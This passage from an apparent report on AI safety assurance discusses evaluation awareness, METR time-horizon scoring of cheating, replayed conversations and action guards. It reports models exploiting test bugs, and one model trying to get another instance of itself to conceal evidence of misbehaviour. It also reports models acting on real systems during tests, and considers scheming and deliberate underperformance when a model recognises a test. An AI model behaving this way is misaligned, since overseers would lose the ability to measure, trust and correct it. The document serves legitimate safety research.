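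The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. This is a poor estimate of the risk from an open connection, because Anthropic does not say how many runs had one, and four of the six came from the same exercise.

Describing the boundary correctly would not have been enough to make such tests safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

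### Three scores for one model

Testers of a general-purpose model also have to choose what to measure. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR obtained very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating:

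| Scoring of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

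An invented example shows how the scores can differ so much. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers exclude those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below, at or above 40 hours, respectively. More attempts would not remove the difference, because it comes from how success is defined.

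How to count cheating depends on the claim. A company that wants working software should count it as failure. If the claim is that a model cannot get around the controls on it, cheating is closer to success, because it shows the ability in question. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. A better solution is to remove the bug and run the task again, though a capable model may find another.

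### When a model can tell a test from use

A language model may detect from a task's wording that it is being tested, and behave differently. Test runs and real use are then not exchangeable, so a test score may not predict behaviour in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as the difference between a model's behaviour in test-like contexts and in contexts that resemble use, without assuming that models are aware in any philosophical sense. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim allows up to 10% in use. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which is above the limit.

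Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, provides evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In 2025, they trained models not to take covert actions against the wishes of the people in charge. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the training reduced covert actions in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced it. Because the researchers intervened on this reasoning, the results are causal evidence that part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

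OpenAI later measured how well a model can recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own earlier runs came from a test or real use. The tests included the scheming tests from the work with Apollo. The model labelled 98.9–100% of the runs in each group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

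To see what this could do to a safety claim, suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations that it takes for tests and 2% of the others. If it recognises 99% of tests, its measured rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 2\% \approx 0.12\%$$

If it takes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is

$$0.0538 \times 0.1\% + 0.9462 \times 2\% \approx 1.9\%$$

The true rate is 16 times the measured rate. Reweighting the test runs could correct this in principle, but only 100 of every 10,000 runs could be mistaken for real use, and the correction would depend almost entirely on those runs.

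These misbehaviour rates are invented, and a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently during one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 models they tested could distinguish tests from real use, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and that the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. They deliberately measured only this ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

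Recognising a test may sometimes have little effect on a model's behaviour. When Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, the model cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions, but most other results changed little, according to a passage from the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The increase is ambiguous, because suspecting that a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would be suspicious of a similar request in real use too.

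Some developers check whether models write that they are in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the language model Beam did this no more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, except in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one group of tests that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in only 1.2% of runs, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

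### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose building tests from real conversations. They take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release.

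That is useful, but too imprecise for a strict acceptance criterion. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed, but the replays were more helpful for the rates that did change.

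Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks. When the second model had the original files, records of past responses and other aids, another model trying to identify the real run chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

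Replays will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Replays also cannot include tasks that nobody has yet given to a model. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not currently use models for. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test because of the task itself, however realistic the details.

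### Assigning responsibility for an agent's actions

An agent's action depends on its model, its instructions, its tools, the people who operate it and sometimes other agents. Several of these contributed to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed:

| Factor | Contribution | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and network | The machines had an open connection | Check every connection before the test |
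| Instructions | They denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to search | List the systems that are in scope |
| Model | One model continued after recognising that a target was real | Train models to stop |
| Operators | Neither company noticed the connection | Monitor the runs as they happen |

Under the but-for test, the open connection was a cause of all three incidents. The instructions probably were too, since Anthropic thinks the models would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test setup and its operation than of the models' alignment. This is plausible, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and never stopped for that reason, whereas a newer research model did.

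The newer model may be better, or its situation may have been easier to recognise. Each incident involved a different model and scenario, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a controlled comparison. To separate these factors, a team could run each of the three models in each of the three scenarios, with true and false statements about internet access. Each of the 18 combinations would need several runs in an environment that really is closed. However, the models might recognise these runs as tests, especially now that the incidents are public.

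Other agents complicate attribution further. METR reports that OpenAI had seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If the second instance had complied, an engineer could have deleted the message and rerun that instance to see whether it would have concealed the evidence anyway. Two instances of one model also have the same weights, so an operator who uses one to check the other cannot assume that they fail independently.

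None of these experiments can determine who had a duty to prevent the harm. A model's developer rarely knows which tools a customer will connect to it, and the customer rarely knows how the developer trained it. Naming an owner for each assumption, as *AI-GRACE* does for each risk, would at least prevent two companies from each believing the other had checked the network.

### Assuring only a bounded application

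One response is to assure only a particular application of the general-purpose model and make no safety claim about the model itself. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft letters to patients. The model can read one patient's record and save a draft, but it cannot send anything. Ordinary software enforces these permissions, so they hold even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Engineers can list the hazards, such as a wrong dose, and test the model on a random sample of the hospital's past letters. Most of the methods used for cars and medical devices then apply.

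The claim's main weakness is its narrow scope. The same model may be available to millions of people for other purposes, and assuring the hospital's letters does not reduce the risk that someone will use it for a cyberattack. Limits also make a product less useful to customers who want a general assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a large toolkit for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems in safety-critical roles. It adds that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

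### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer can instead argue that its model cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", to take an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). This argument covers open-ended use more completely than any other because, if the claim is true, nobody needs to know where people will use the model, what they will ask or what it will try to do.

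Recent evaluations rely on weaker versions of this argument. METR judged that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, posed a low risk of automating AI research or of spreading copies of itself beyond human control. Part of the evidence was its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Claude Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison supports a safety claim only if the more capable model is safe enough.

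The argument becomes weaker as models improve. Under METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol has about four times the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting cheating as success is the more cautious choice for a claim of inability, but it gives a time horizon too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend in capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

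Tests meant to show that a model cannot do something also assume that it does its best. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, and its score would understate what it can do. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because it could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

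Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that many safety cases for advanced models begin only when the model is ready for release. The developer then argues that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aviation, tests are only one part of an argument that also covers years of design decisions. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training and change the training to address them, for example by limiting what a model learns about biological weapons. Such changes would better support an argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability than failed attempts to find that capability would.

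### Constraining actions with a model of the environment

The third response is to assume that a model may be capable of harm and to check each action before it takes effect. Guaranteed Safe AI is the most ambitious version, but a simple guard works on the same principle. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. A separate program could allow a payment only if the recipient is a registered supplier, the amount matches an invoice and the day's total stays below a limit. The guard's decision doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the payment or whether the agent can recognise a test. Engineers can also verify a short program much more thoroughly than a language model.

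The guard is only as reliable as its model of the environment. In Anthropic's exercises, the premise was that every reachable computer was simulated. A guard that checked actions against this premise would have approved an attack on a real company, even with a formal proof that it applied its rules correctly. A guard with a fixed list of permitted addresses would have blocked the attack, because its check would not have depended on what else was connected.

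Such a list works when the task needs only a few known systems. An agent that has to research an unfamiliar subject on the web cannot have a complete list in advance, and a harmless-looking message to a stranger can have effects that no available model predicts. The guard must either block much of what makes the agent useful or allow actions whose consequences it cannot calculate. Engineers can write down nearly everything an action can change in a payment system because a bank has already defined the accounts, amounts and permissions, but nobody has a comparable description of what an agent can affect through a web browser.
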